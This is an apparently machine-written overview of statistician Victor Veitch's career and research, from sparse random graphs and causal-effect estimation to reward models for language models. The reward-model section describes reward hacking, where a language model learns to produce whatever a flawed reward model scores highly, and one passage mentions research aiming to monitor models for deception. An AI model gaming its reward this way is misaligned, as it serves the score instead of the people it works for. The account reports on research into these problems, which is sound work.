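# Victor Veitch: career and research, from network statistics to the inner workings of language models

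## Education, posts, students and public views

Victor Veitch is a statistician at the University of Chicago who also works at Google DeepMind, an AI research laboratory. He began in quantum computing, wrote a prize-winning doctoral thesis on random models of networks, and then turned to causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. His recent work is on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and how they represent concepts internally.

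Suppose a crisis helpline wants to know whether a conversation technique helps people. The *causal effect* of the technique is how much the outcome would change if an intervention made counsellors adopt it and all else stayed the same. But counsellors may use the technique mostly in the hardest conversations. Severity is then a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes a plain comparison misleading. Suppose counsellors use the technique in 80 of 100 severe conversations and 20 of 100 mild ones, and it raises the share of good outcomes from 40% to 50% in the severe group and from 80% to 90% in the mild one. Then 58% of the conversations with the technique end well, against 72% of those without it, so the technique looks harmful even though it helps in both groups.

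A *counterfactual* is what one would have observed if one feature had been different, such as the same sentence written about a woman instead of a man. Veitch's example, from a project description at Chicago, is a medical diagnosis, which should not change if someone edits the patient's zip code. An *embedding* is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model learns to represent a word, a text or a member of a network. Similar items tend to get similar numbers. Embeddings can help researchers study cause and effect, as in the helpline example. There may be no record of how severe each conversation was, but the words often indicate it, and an embedding turns those words into numbers that a statistician can adjust for.

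### From quantum computing to Chicago

Veitch comes from Waterloo, Ontario, and earned a BSc in mathematical physics at the University of Waterloo, then an MMath for work in quantum computation. To understand where a quantum computer's advantage over an ordinary one comes from, Veitch, Christopher Ferrie, David Gross and Joseph Emerson studied a way of describing quantum states by numbers that behave like probabilities, except that some can be negative. In 2012 they proved that, for the class of circuits they considered, an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any computation whose description contains no negative numbers. A quantum computer of this type therefore needs negativity to be faster than an ordinary one.

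Veitch earned a doctorate in statistics at the University of Toronto under Daniel Roy. He was still a candidate in January 2017, when McGill Statistics (2017) announced his talk on models for sparse networks, in which most possible links are absent. His thesis, *(Sparse) Exchangeable Random Graphs*, won the 2018 Pierre Robillard Award for the year's best thesis in probability or statistics defended at a Canadian university. The Statistical Society of Canada, in *Victor Veitch* (2018), called the thesis's contributions to network data analysis "foundational", but that word carries slightly less weight because the society thanks Roy as the person mainly responsible for the text.

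By then Veitch had moved to Columbia University in New York as a Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellow in statistics, where he worked with the groups of David Blei and Peter Orbanz. Blei's group is best known for topic models, which sort large collections of text by theme. Orbanz works on the mathematics of symmetry in data, which is close to the subject of Veitch's thesis. At Columbia, Veitch combined his interests in networks and causal effects.

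On 3 April 2020, Veitch announced two jobs on Twitter (now X): an assistant professorship in statistics and data science at the University of Chicago, starting the following 1 January, and a research scientist post at Google "until then". The university's profile from about the time Veitch arrived, *Victor Veitch, First UChicago Data Science Faculty, Builds “Safe and Credible” AI*, confirms both employers but not the starting day. The Google job continued past its planned end, as the profile mentions a "continuing role" with the causality group at Google Cambridge, the company's office in Massachusetts.

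The same profile introduces Veitch as the first faculty hire of Chicago's new data science initiative. The computer science department ran a nearly identical text, the University of Chicago's *Victor Veitch, New UChicago Data Science Faculty, Builds “Safe and Credible” AI*, with "one of the first" in place of "the first", which is safer because it is true either way. The scale of the plan apparently attracted Veitch. He told the university that many universities were expanding in data science, but Chicago's programme struck him as the most ambitious because it treated the subject as a new field with its own open problems to identify.

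Veitch is probably still an assistant professor in late 2026. His departmental profile, *Victor Veitch*, gives that rank but was last updated in July 2023. A more recent University of Chicago faculty list gives the same rank. It dates from 2025 or later, because it includes the statistician Li Ma, who moved from Duke University that year according to Ma's own CV. Veitch's rank may have changed since then, as someone who started in January 2021 would usually come up for tenure around now.

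The July 2023 profile still gives Veitch's Google affiliation as "Google Cambridge", while Veitch's X account in 2026 gives "Google DeepMind". Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023, so the new name may reflect a reorganisation more than a change of job. The exact date Veitch's affiliation changed is not public.

The US Office of Naval Research and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, have funded the group's work on language models.

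### Students and collaborators

Kiho Park has been Veitch's central collaborator in recent years. Park studied statistics and mathematics at Seoul National University and began a doctorate in statistics at the University of Chicago in September 2021, with Veitch as adviser. Their first joint paper on language models, written with Yo Joong Choe, came out in November 2023. Park gave a master's presentation in February 2025 with the same title as the later dissertation, *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026). The university scheduled the defence for 23 April 2026, and the dissertation followed in June. It combines three studies into a mathematical account of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents a high-level concept as a direction in the space of its embeddings.

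Park's homepage has been out of date for some time and still describes Park as a third-year student. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the latest affiliation on record. It lists Park, Todd Nief and Veitch at Chicago. It is not known whether Park has since taken a post elsewhere.

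Choe was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago and names Veitch as the person he worked with there. He finished a joint doctorate in statistics and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023 and joined Chicago's Data Science Institute that September, according to the University of Chicago. His other research, on statistical methods that stay valid however often an analyst looks at the incoming data, has little to do with language models. He left in 2025 and is now an assistant professor of decision sciences at the business school INSEAD, according to INSEAD's *Yo Joong (YJ) Choe*.

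Yibo Jiang took a doctorate in computer science under Veitch, working closely with another Chicago researcher, Bryon Aragam, and is now a quantitative researcher at Jump Trading. Jiang's papers with Veitch show how the group's subject changed. The first, in 2022, was about predictors that keep working when the data come from a new setting, and the second, in 2023, was about what embeddings mean. By 2024 the two of them, with Aragam and others, were explaining why language models should represent concepts as directions. Jiang also joined Park, Choe and Veitch on a paper about categories and hierarchies of concepts, which won a best paper award at an ICML workshop in 2024. The International Conference on Learning Representations then chose it for an oral presentation in 2025, as it did for 1.8% of papers.

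Irina Cristali's research interests shifted in a similar way. Cristali came to Chicago from Duke, is listed among the University of Chicago's 2021 master's alumni, and went on to a doctorate in statistics under Veitch. In the third year, the university listed random graphs among Cristali's interests. A year later, Cristali was using embeddings to estimate peer contagion (how much people in a network adopt the behaviour of those they are linked to) and had also begun to study CLIP and DALL-E 2, two OpenAI models that connect pictures with text.

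David Reber, a doctoral student in computer science, studies what it means to locate a human-understandable concept inside a language model and how anyone could check such a claim, according to a University of Chicago profile. This is the question that matters most to the rest of the group's language model research. Reber is motivated largely by AI safety, and in particular hopes to monitor models for long-term planning and deception.

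### Views on data science and AI

Veitch's best-known general claim, made in the Chicago profile of about 2021, is that "all applied problems in data science are problems of causal inference". He argued that people want to know what will happen if they do something, and that they cannot learn this from a correlation or a prediction. One of his examples was his work with Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that counsels people by text message. He was using transcripts to find out which approaches do most to help someone out of a crisis.

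The claim is too strong if taken literally, since a post office that wants a machine to read handwritten addresses needs only good predictions. But it holds for many of the questions that people bring to a statistician, including most of those in medicine and public policy, where someone is choosing between treatments or programmes.

Veitch told the University of Chicago that machine learning models often do well at predictive tasks "for really stupid reasons". They rely on patterns that happen to work in the data at hand. He thinks people always have some causal model in mind when they make a decision, and this part of his research aims to build such knowledge into the behaviour of predictive systems. He added that the goal is to make the systems act in line with people's values, not to make them more like people, and that in the long run acting on those values may not mean making human-like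 decisions at all.

In the same interview, Veitch ranked alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want them to, among the most important problems facing humanity. The university's writer linked this view to an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and wrote that this interest had encouraged Veitch to concentrate on machine learning. The writer also suggested that causal methods might help to "stave off" a malevolent AI, which goes further than anything Veitch is quoted as saying.

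He came closer to it in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The statement is undated, but it describes him as an assistant professor at Chicago, so it cannot predate his appointment there. Veitch wrote in *Victor Veitch* that he wants to do the work that has the greatest impact on human wellbeing. He considered strong AI (usually taken to mean AI with the general intellectual abilities of a person) plausible in the near term and thought its arrival would shape everything after it, "so, we should get it right". He called it a bonus that safety research also leads to problems of fundamental importance for understanding machine learning.

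In the same statement, Veitch connected this concern to his own field. He argued that good decisions seem to depend on the causal structure of the world, so causal reasoning must be a key component of any future AI system. Researchers would then need to work out how to build causal understanding into a system and how this affects its trustworthiness. In the nearer term, he expected the same tools to help with models that fail when their data change in apparently harmless ways, and with explaining a system's decisions.

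The first step of that argument is easier to accept than the second. An AI system may well need causal knowledge to make sound decisions, but a large enough model might acquire that knowledge from its training data without anyone building it in by design. Veitch's later research is compatible with either possibility. Much of it examines what language models have already learned and uses causal ideas to define precisely what it would mean for a model to represent a concept.

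Veitch is blunter about the field's habits. In September 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose one of his papers for a spotlight, a mark of distinction. He said he was happy about it but that the review process was still "badly broken". In July 2021, while reviewing for the same conference, he complained that most of the papers he had received were nowhere near ready for publication, and called for some way to discourage people from submitting such papers in the hope of getting lucky. In 2022 he said it was "totally nuts" to think it wrong to publicly point out flaws in high-profile papers.

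Veitch is not known to have discussed strong AI or the importance of alignment again in 2025 or 2026. In his most prominent public comment of that period, on 19 February 2026, he recommended his new paper with Park, Nief and Choe and wrote that it had "dramatically changed" his understanding of models' internal representations.

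## Random networks and causal effects: the Toronto and Columbia work

### A model for sparse networks

Veitch's doctoral work at Toronto began with a defect in the standard statistical models of networks. Those models assume that shuffling the list of members changes no probabilities, and that a small network looks like a piece of a larger one. A theorem that David Aldous and Douglas Hoover proved around 1980 implies that any model satisfying both assumptions is equivalent to giving each member a random number between 0 and 1 and using a fixed function W to turn the two numbers of any pair into the chance of a link. Unless W is zero, which means no links at all, the average number of links per person grows in proportion to the population. If W averages 1%, for example, a person in a town of 1,000 has about 10 friends, and a person in a country of 10 million has about 100,000.

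Real networks are sparse, meaning the share of possible links that exist shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Some statisticians had reproduced this sparsity by taking a dense model and deleting links at random, removing a larger share in larger networks. But with this method, recording one more member would require erasing some links already recorded.

Veitch and Roy (2015), in *The Class of Random Graphs Arising from Exchangeable Random Measures*, kept the shuffling symmetry but applied it to a different object. Following François Caron and Emily Fox, they represented a network as a scatter of points in the plane, one for each link. The model builds a network as follows:

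1. Scatter candidate members at random over a quarter-plane, on average one per unit of area. A candidate's horizontal position is its label, which is only a name. Its vertical position is a hidden trait.
2. Link each pair of candidates with probability W(x, y), where x and y are their hidden traits. These can now be any positive numbers, and W usually falls towards zero as they grow.
3. To read off a network of size ν, keep only the links between candidates whose labels are below ν, and drop every candidate without such a link.

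Dropping the unlinked candidates makes sparse networks possible. Infinitely many candidates have labels below ν, but nearly all of them have hidden traits so large that they have no links yet. As ν grows, more of them acquire a first link and enter the network. A candidate with trait x has νμ(x) links on average, where μ(x) = ∫W(x, y)dy, so it has at least one link with probability 1 − e^(−νμ(x)). The expected number of members is therefore ν∫(1 − e^(−νμ(x)))dx, and the expected number of links is ½ν²∬W(x, y)dxdy.

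One of the paper's examples is W(x, y) = 1/((1+x)²(1+y)²). With this W, the number of links grows as ν² and the number of members as ν^1.5. If ν quadruples, there are 16 times as many links and 8 times as many members, but 64 times as many pairs, so the share of pairs with a link falls to a quarter of what it was. A few members have a very large number of links while most have only a handful, as in many social networks.

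Veitch and Roy proved that every network model with this symmetry has this form, apart from two uninteresting extras (isolated pairs, and stars whose outer members link only to the centre). The older dense models are the special case in which W is zero beyond some point. The result is strong because it derives the model from a symmetry, whereas earlier sparse models were often designed to have one realistic property and were unrealistic in other ways. However, the model cannot include members without links, so a friendship survey in which some people name nobody needs separate treatment.

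The size ν was also hard to interpret, since real surveys don't select people by whether their label is below 15, for example. Veitch and Roy (2016) explained it in *Sampling and Estimation for (Sparse) Exchangeable Graphs* using what they called p-sampling, which keeps each member independently with probability p, then discards anyone left without links. If p is r/s, p-sampling turns a network of size s into one with exactly the distribution of a network of size r. So ν is a sample size, and halving it is like keeping a random half of the members.

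Their estimator of W is simple. It is a picture of the network as a grid, with a row and a column for each member, in which each square is 1/s wide and is black if the two members have a link. Generating a new network from it amounts to resampling the members of the old one with replacement. Veitch and Roy proved that, as the observed network grows, networks of any fixed size generated this way come to have the same distribution as networks from the true model. If s is unknown, the estimator leaves out the scale of W, which is impossible to recover because stretching W and shrinking s to match produces the same networks. The estimator is more a foundation than a practical tool, since it contains only the raw links and no summary of the network's structure.

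### From sampling to embeddings

At Columbia, Veitch applied the sampling idea to training prediction models. Training usually means reducing a model's average error over many separate examples, but a network does not split into separate examples, because every link involves two members. In *Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Gradient Descent for Relational Data*, Veitch, Austern and colleagues (2018) let the analyst decide what counts as an example by choosing a way to draw small random pieces of the network. Training then minimizes the expected error on such a piece. There is no general rule for choosing the best sampling scheme, so they treated the scheme as part of the model, like the choice of predictor, a solution they described as "give up and declare victory".

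Training repeatedly draws a piece of the network, measures the model's error on it and adjusts the model slightly to reduce that error. Because the same sampling scheme defines both the goal and the pieces, the adjustments are right on average without any further mathematics. In the main application, the model gives each member of the network an embedding and uses it to predict both the member's links and labels such as a blog's topics.

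The group hid half the labels in a network of 10,312 blogs and tried to predict them. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, p-sampling reached 0.30 and a standard scheme based on random walks reached 0.20. In a network of 3,890 proteins, the scores were 0.30 and 0.25. The published scores for Node2Vec, a popular embedding method, were 0.26 on the blogs and 0.18 on the proteins, but Node2Vec learns its embeddings before it uses any labels, so comparing it with p-sampling doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling scheme. When Veitch and colleagues also trained in two stages, p-sampling had a smaller lead over the random-walk scheme on the blogs (0.22 against 0.18) and tied with it on the proteins. P-sampling came out of pure theory but was competitive in practice, though how much it helped depended on the data.

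### Embeddings in place of confounders

Suppose someone wants to know whether including a theorem helps a paper get into a conference. The theorem is the "treatment", the statistician's word for any supposed cause, medical or not. In an invented set of 200 papers, the acceptances are as follows:

| Field | With a theorem | Without a theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
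| Applied | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both | 44 of 100 (44%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The plain comparison suggests that including a theorem raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 18 percentage points, but within each field it makes no difference. Field is a confounder because theory papers contain more theorems and this conference also accepts them more often. Anyone who knows each paper's field can adjust for it by calculating the difference in acceptance rates within each field and averaging those differences.

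But the field, like severity in the helpline example, may be missing from the data and show only in the text, here the abstracts. Analysts can't compare papers with identical abstracts, because no two are alike. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved a theorem in 1983 that avoids the need for exact matches. If adjusting for the full information would remove the confounding, then adjusting for the *propensity score*, the probability of treatment given that information, removes it too. In the example, the score is 80% for theory papers and 20% for applied ones. An analyst who can predict those probabilities from the abstract doesn't need to identify the field, and embeddings are good at this kind of prediction.

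Veitch, Wang and Blei (2019), in *Using Embeddings to Correct for Unobserved Confounding in Networks*, applied this to people in a social network. Friends tend to resemble each other, so a person's links carry information about unrecorded traits. The method trains each person's embedding to predict their links, treatment and outcome together. It then puts the predicted treatments and outcomes into a standard formula for the average causal effect.

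This works only if the embeddings capture everything about the confounders that matters for predicting treatment and outcome. Veitch and colleagues called this assumption "the crux of the method", and the data cannot confirm it. They also assumed no contagion, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect a friend's outcome.

They tested the method on 79,000 users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. The links and the users' traits were real, but the treatments and outcomes were simulated, with a true effect of 1. When the hidden confounder was the user's district and its influence was strong, the unadjusted estimate was 4.51. The adjustment lowered it to 2.03, removing about 70% of the error. When the confounder was age or the date of joining, the adjustment removed only about a quarter of the error. Friends often live near each other, so a user's district is probably easier to predict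 from the links than their age. With district as the confounder, embeddings trained on the links alone gave 4.55, slightly worse than no adjustment.

Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, did the same with text. They took BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and trained it further to fill in hidden words while also predicting treatment and outcome. In a simulation built on real abstracts, the true effect was 0.06, the plain comparison gave 0.14, and the adapted BERT gave 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the final formula. BERT embeddings without the extra training gave −0.25 or worse. The group's second method, a topic model adapted in the same way, did poorly when confounding was severe. It estimated a true effect of 0.03 as 0.32, further off than the plain comparison's 0.16.

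They then studied 11,778 real computer science papers. Those containing the word "Theorem" had an acceptance rate 21 percentage points higher than the rest, and adjusting for the abstracts reduced this difference to between 16 and 18 points. Papers with fashionable words such as "deep" or "neural" in the title had an acceptance rate 8 points higher before adjustment, but 2 or 3 points lower after it. Veitch and colleagues concluded that confounding explains much of the apparent effects, which fits the result for fashionable titles better than the result for theorems. The remaining 16 to 18 points may not be causal either, because an abstract reveals a paper's subject but much less about its quality, and good researchers might both prove more theorems and get more papers accepted.

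Both studies also tested cases where the network or text misses part of the confounding. The estimates got worse as the missing part grew, but they stayed closer to the truth than the plain comparison. This advantage may not hold in real data. In both simulations, the captured and missing parts of the confounder pushed the estimate in the same direction, so removing either was bound to help. Real confounders can push in opposite directions. If field makes theorems look 10 points too helpful and some unrecorded factor makes them look 10 points too harmful, the plain comparison is right by luck, and adjusting for field alone makes the estimate 10 points too low.

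The approach is still in circulation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), which also uses text embeddings to remove confounding, cites the 2019 method.

### Dragonnet

The same idea works for ordinary records, such as a patient's age, income and illness. In *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Shi, Blei and Veitch (2019) built a neural network for this purpose, named Dragonnet for its three heads. Its first layers turn a person's record into an embedding, which the three heads use to predict the outcome with treatment, the outcome without treatment, and the probability of treatment. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predicted outcomes across everyone.

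The probability of treatment does not appear in that calculation, but having to predict it changes the shared representation. Suppose a genetic marker strongly affects recovery but has no influence on who gets the drug. A network trained only to predict recovery would use much of its capacity on the marker, which cannot be a confounder and is mostly noise for estimating the average effect. Training the network to predict treatment as well pushes the representation towards facts that influence who gets the drug, which is where confounding comes from. Dragonnet should therefore be worse at predicting outcomes but better at estimating effects, and Shi and colleagues found this. Its advantage also grew with the number of recorded facts that affected only the outcome. In a randomised trial, neglecting such facts can be a disadvantage, because there is no confounding to remove and adjusting for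 them makes the estimate more precise.

They also added a term to the training objective, which they called targeted regularisation. Write Q for the predicted outcome, g for the predicted probability of treatment, and t for the treatment (1 or 0). The new term is the squared error of a corrected prediction, Q + ε[t/g − (1−t)/(1−g)], where ε is a number fitted along with the rest of the model. At the best ε, the errors in the corrected prediction, each multiplied by the factor in square brackets, sum to zero. In large samples, estimates that meet this condition are as precise as possible if the outcome and treatment models are both right, and they still approach the truth if only one of them is.

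The first test was a standard benchmark from the Infant Health and Development Program, with 747 children and simulated outcomes. The main baseline was TARNET, which is essentially Dragonnet without the treatment head. The differences were tiny, with an average error of 0.13 for TARNET, 0.12 for Dragonnet and 0.11 for Dragonnet with the extra term. In a larger test on 101 datasets from a 2018 competition, the average error fell much more, from 1.45 for TARNET to 0.55 for Dragonnet and 0.35 with the extra term. But Dragonnet beat TARNET on only 63% of these datasets, so its average improvement comes mostly from large gains on some of them.

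The result also depends on whom the analyst leaves out. It is common to exclude people whose estimated probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1, since they have few comparable counterparts. An appendix to the paper gives the average errors for three cut-offs:

| Probabilities kept | TARNET | Dragonnet | Dragonnet with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 99% | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3% to 97% | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
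| 10% to 90% | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

TARNET performs best with the strictest cut-off. Comparing each method's best result is fairer, and by that measure Dragonnet with the extra term still leads, 0.35 versus 0.44. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the fourfold reduction in the main results.

Dragonnet still performs fairly well. On data from a 2016 competition, *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) reports an error of 0.15 for Dragonnet's estimate of the average effect and 0.26 for the R-learner's. The R-learner is a rival method that first removes the predictable part of treatment and outcome, in this case with boosted decision trees. It was better at estimating effects for individuals, with an error of 1.64 compared with Dragonnet's 1.87.

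The newer competitors are networks that are trained on many simulated datasets and can then estimate effects in new data without further training. On data from the same competition, *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that one of these, CausalPFN, had an error of 0.239 for individual effects, compared with 0.934 for TARNET. But in simulated clinical studies, *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) found that CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect much less than 95% of the time. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compared several such networks on four benchmarks and found no consistent winner.

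Dragonnet is no longer an obvious first choice, but researchers still compare new methods with it and build on its parts. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders* (2026) includes such a comparison. *Targeted Deep Survival Contrasts* (2026) adapts Dragonnet's design to survival times, and *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effect on CVR with Targeted Regularization* (2026) develops Dragonnet's extra training term to estimate effects on conversion rates, such as how often shoppers buy.

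### How strong an unseen confounder would have to be

Dragonnet assumes that the records contain every confounder, and the embedding methods assume that the network or text does. Neither assumption can be tested from the data, so Veitch and Zaveri (2020), in *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis*, asked instead how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the result. They show this with a graph called an Austen plot, named after Jane Austen.

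The plot measures a confounder's strength in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its influence on treatment is the gap it creates between the treated and the untreated in average probability of treatment. Its influence on the outcome is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that it explains. In the invented example, the average probability of a theorem, given the field, is 68% among papers with theorems and 32% among those without, so field has a treatment influence of 0.36. It explains less than 7% of the remaining variation in acceptance. That was enough to produce an apparent 18-point effect where there was none, so a confounder can seriously bias an estimate without being a good predictor of the outcome.

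The curve on an Austen plot shows how strongly a missing confounder would have to influence the treatment and the outcome to produce a bias of a chosen size, usually the size of the estimated effect. A dot for each recorded factor shows how strongly that factor influences both, after accounting for the other factors. An expert can use the dots to judge whether a missing confounder could plausibly be as strong as age or income, for example. The method needs only the predictions of the original analysis, so it works with any model, including a neural network. It builds on an earlier method by the economist Guido Imbens, which required simple equations for treatment and outcome.

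A study of drug combinations for blood pressure estimated a benefit of about 2 points. A missing confounder as strong as age could have produced all of that benefit, but one only as strong as any of the other recorded factors could not. A study that linked attendance at child development centres to higher IQ looked safe, since a missing confounder only as strong as any of the recorded groups of factors could not have overturned its conclusion.

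Veitch and Zaveri checked the method by deleting a known confounder and measuring how far the estimate moved. Removing age shifted the blood pressure estimate by 0.53, while the method had predicted 1.91. The method also overestimated the bias in the two other studies they tried. It tends to overestimate because it assumes that a confounder's influences all add up, when they can partly cancel. A reassuring plot is therefore more trustworthy, but the warning about the blood pressure study was probably too severe.

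Three tests is a small number, and the dots can also understate a missing confounder's influence. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett constructed a case in which a missing confounder identical to a recorded factor has a stronger influence than that factor's dot suggests. Veitch and Zaveri therefore recommended the plots only for broad conclusions that would be obvious to an expert, such as that a job programme probably works.

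The original analyst can easily add the plots afterwards, but a reader with only the published estimate cannot draw one, because it requires a prediction for every person in the study. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) notes that few methods let readers make such a check themselves, and proposes one that needs no numerical computation.

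## Causal reasoning applied to predictors and reward models

Veitch's earlier work on treatment effects used prediction to answer causal questions. At Google, Veitch used causal reasoning to help define which features of the input should affect a predictor's output, with the aim of making the predictor reliable.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models with equal held-out scores can behave very differently in use. They called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many such models, since arbitrary choices then determine which one it produces. Veitch is one of the paper's 40 authors, most of whom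 were at Google.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.1 if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.2 and D is 10, so it is impossible to tell the two pairs apart from early case counts. Yet about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 15% with the second.

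The same thing happens in large neural networks. The group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

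In another experiment, 100 versions of BERT rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings all correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The group then had each version compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two similarity ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession, at 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the version. So a model can rely less on gender without losing accuracy on the main task. But testing on held-out data does not show which model that is, and developers can only test for the shortcuts they think of.

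### Predictions that ignore an irrelevant feature

Relying on gender in this way is an example of a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps prediction on the data at hand but that a sound predictor should ignore. Developers often look for such patterns by changing one detail of a text and checking whether the prediction changes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues defined what passing this test means and proposed a way to train models that pass it. All four authors were at Google Research, and Veitch was also at Chicago.

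Let X be the text, Z the feature that should not matter, and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f has *counterfactual invariance* if its output would be the same whatever value Z took, that is, if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any z and z′. For example, a model that predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful might need to give the same answer for enthusiastic and disappointed versions of the review.

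Real data contain only one of the two versions, so nobody can check this definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derived a condition that an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. Such a predictor can use only the parts of the text that Z does not affect, and the condition this implies depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

With helpfulness votes, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers click "helpful" more readily. Sentiment and votes are then correlated, but the parts of the text that sentiment does not affect should be the same, on average, in positive and negative reviews. An invariant predictor's outputs should therefore have the same distribution in both groups.

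With film reviews, the label causes the text, because reviewers write to explain the star rating they have chosen. Suppose a predictor should ignore genre, but 70% of romantic comedies and only 40% of horror films get good ratings. A predictor that ignored genre and was right 90% of the time would predict a good rating for 66% of the comedies and 42% of the horror films. Its outputs differ between genres because the ratings do, and forcing them to match would make it less accurate. The outputs should instead have the same distribution across genres *among films with the same rating*. This condition can also apply when the text causes the label, if the spurious correlation comes from how someone selected the data.

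Research on fairness already used both conditions. If Z is a characteristic such as sex or race, the first is demographic parity and the second is equalised odds, and a predictor usually cannot satisfy both. The result gives a reason to choose one over the other, though Veitch and colleagues left open whether that choice would be ethically sound.

To enforce the condition, they added a penalty to the usual training error. The penalty measures how far apart the distributions of predictions are for different values of Z, either overall or separately for each label. Training this way requires a record of Z, or a stand-in, such as the star rating when Z is sentiment, but no rewritten texts. Meeting the condition does not guarantee invariance, because changing Z could still raise some predictions and lower others while leaving the distributions equal.

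The experiments tested whether the penalty works anyway. In one, the group altered "the" and "a" in some Amazon reviews, for example to "thexxxxx", so that the odd spelling correlated with the star rating. They then switched the spelling and counted how many predictions changed. The rating causes the text here, so the penalty should be applied separately for each label. With this per-label penalty, 1.4% of predictions changed, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the overall penalty.

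They also swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable, while the wrong penalty sometimes made them less stable than no penalty at all. They then changed how strongly sentiment was correlated with helpfulness in the test data. When the correlation was reversed, an ordinary model did worse than guessing. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, though they were slightly less accurate on data like the training set.

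The method depends on the analyst knowing the causal direction. It also assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by Z are statistically independent of Z, an assumption that can easily fail. In the review example, whether a product is a book affects both the topic and the sentiment of a review, so the two are correlated. The penalty would then discourage the model from using the topic, even if the topic is a legitimate guide to helpfulness.

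### Transforming and combining rewards

By 2024 Veitch was also working on *reward models*, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these scores to train language models. A reward model is another imperfect predictor, but its errors do more damage because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highly. If lists score well, for example, it learns to write lists. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

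A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r such that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training then adjusts the language model to raise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has weight 1, the ideal model gives each answer its original probability times e^r, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

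*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) identified a flaw in this. Suppose people would prefer one answer to a decent reference answer 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice much difference between the two. But the odds of being preferred to the reference are 99 to 1 for the first and 999 to 1 for the second, so training increases the second answer's probability relative to the first about tenfold. The reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish between such good answers either.

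They solve this by replacing r with log σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference answer, whose score is r_ref. The second answer now gains only a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. For answers that score well below the reference, the new score still rises almost as fast as the old one, so training concentrates on improving bad answers.

The transformation also gives a sensible way to combine several goals. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Adding the raw scores multiplies the odds, which gives 81 for both answers, so they tie. Adding the transformed scores multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45, so training favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8. The transformed sum acts like a logical "and"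 because the product is the probability that an answer is good in both respects. This is exact only if the two judgements of any given answer are independent, which is doubtful for human judges, since someone who finds an answer offensive may also rate it as less helpful.

Zihao Wang, from Chicago, did this work as an intern at Google DeepMind, and all the other authors had Google affiliations. They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. At every distance from the original model, training on transformed scores gave better answers than training on raw ones, as judged by two other models. The model trained on transformed scores also produced fewer lists and fewer suggestions to consult a professional. When the aim was to be both helpful and harmless, adding transformed scores worked better than the best weighted sum of raw scores.

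The main difficulty is choosing the reference. If it is too low, training stops improving answers too early, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For helpfulness alone, the group set it at the score that 85% of the original model's answers fell below. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw scores.

### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler way to use a reward model is to draw n answers from the language model and return the one with the highest score. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, all at Chicago, evaluated this *best-of-n* method by how often its answer beats a single answer from the original model and how far the method moves from that model.

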